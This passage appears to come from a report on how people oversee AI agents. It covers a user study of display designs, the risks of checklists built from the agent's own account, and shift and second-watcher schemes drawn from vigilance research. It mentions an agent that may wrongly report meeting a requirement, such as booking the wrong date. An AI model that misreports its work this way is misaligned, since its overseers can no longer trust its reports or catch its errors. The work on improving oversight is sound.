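| **Correct answers rejected** | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Average time to catch a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because participants raised two fewer false alarms. They found errors about 40 seconds faster but didn't find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

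The ticks are a likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A tick beside "Friday 12 March" would make the Porto error harder to catch. Showing the date exactly as it appears on the hotel's page would be safer, because the user could compare it with the request without relying on the agent's account.

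Highlighting seems useful for the narrower problem of small type. One participant had struggled to find a detail on a crowded screenshot in the ordinary display, and another said they might have missed something without the highlight. In a live view, drawing a box around each field as the agent changes it would similarly help users notice changes they would otherwise overlook. It would help less with errors of omission, such as missing recipes because the agent never scrolled down, since there would be nothing to highlight.

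### Shifts, rotation and a second watcher

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, proposes that organisations schedule oversight in shifts, so that several people share long or high-stakes jobs. It also suggests enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it themselves. The paper draws on earlier research but does not test these proposals on people overseeing agents.

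Scheduled breaks and periods of doing the task by hand are aimed mainly at lapses and fatigue, though doing the task by hand might also remind people what can go wrong. A timetable has an advantage over asking people to stop when they feel tired, because it doesn't depend on their noticing that they are tired.

Bergum and Lehr came close to testing a shift system. Pairs of trainees watched the lamps for 150 minutes, and each trainee took four ten-minute breaks while the other kept watching. Detection declined only slightly, both in these pairs and in pairs who watched together throughout with occasional visits from a sergeant. The differences between the arrangements were not significant.

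A second watcher helped more clearly when partners could tell each other about signals. These pairs kept detection high for 90 minutes, while trainees working alone got worse after the first half hour. Some of the pairs' advantage is arithmetic, since two people who each independently catch 60% of signals will catch 84% between them. When partners could talk about anything except the signals, neither did significantly better than someone working alone.

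Two people travelling to Porto could watch the booking together, and a company could ask a second employee to check an agent's larger payments. Taking turns watching is harder with an agent than with a ring of lamps, because someone who takes over partway through a booking has to learn what the user asked for before they can tell that April is the wrong month. The trainees watching the lamps didn't have this problem, since an unlit lamp meant the same thing to all of them.
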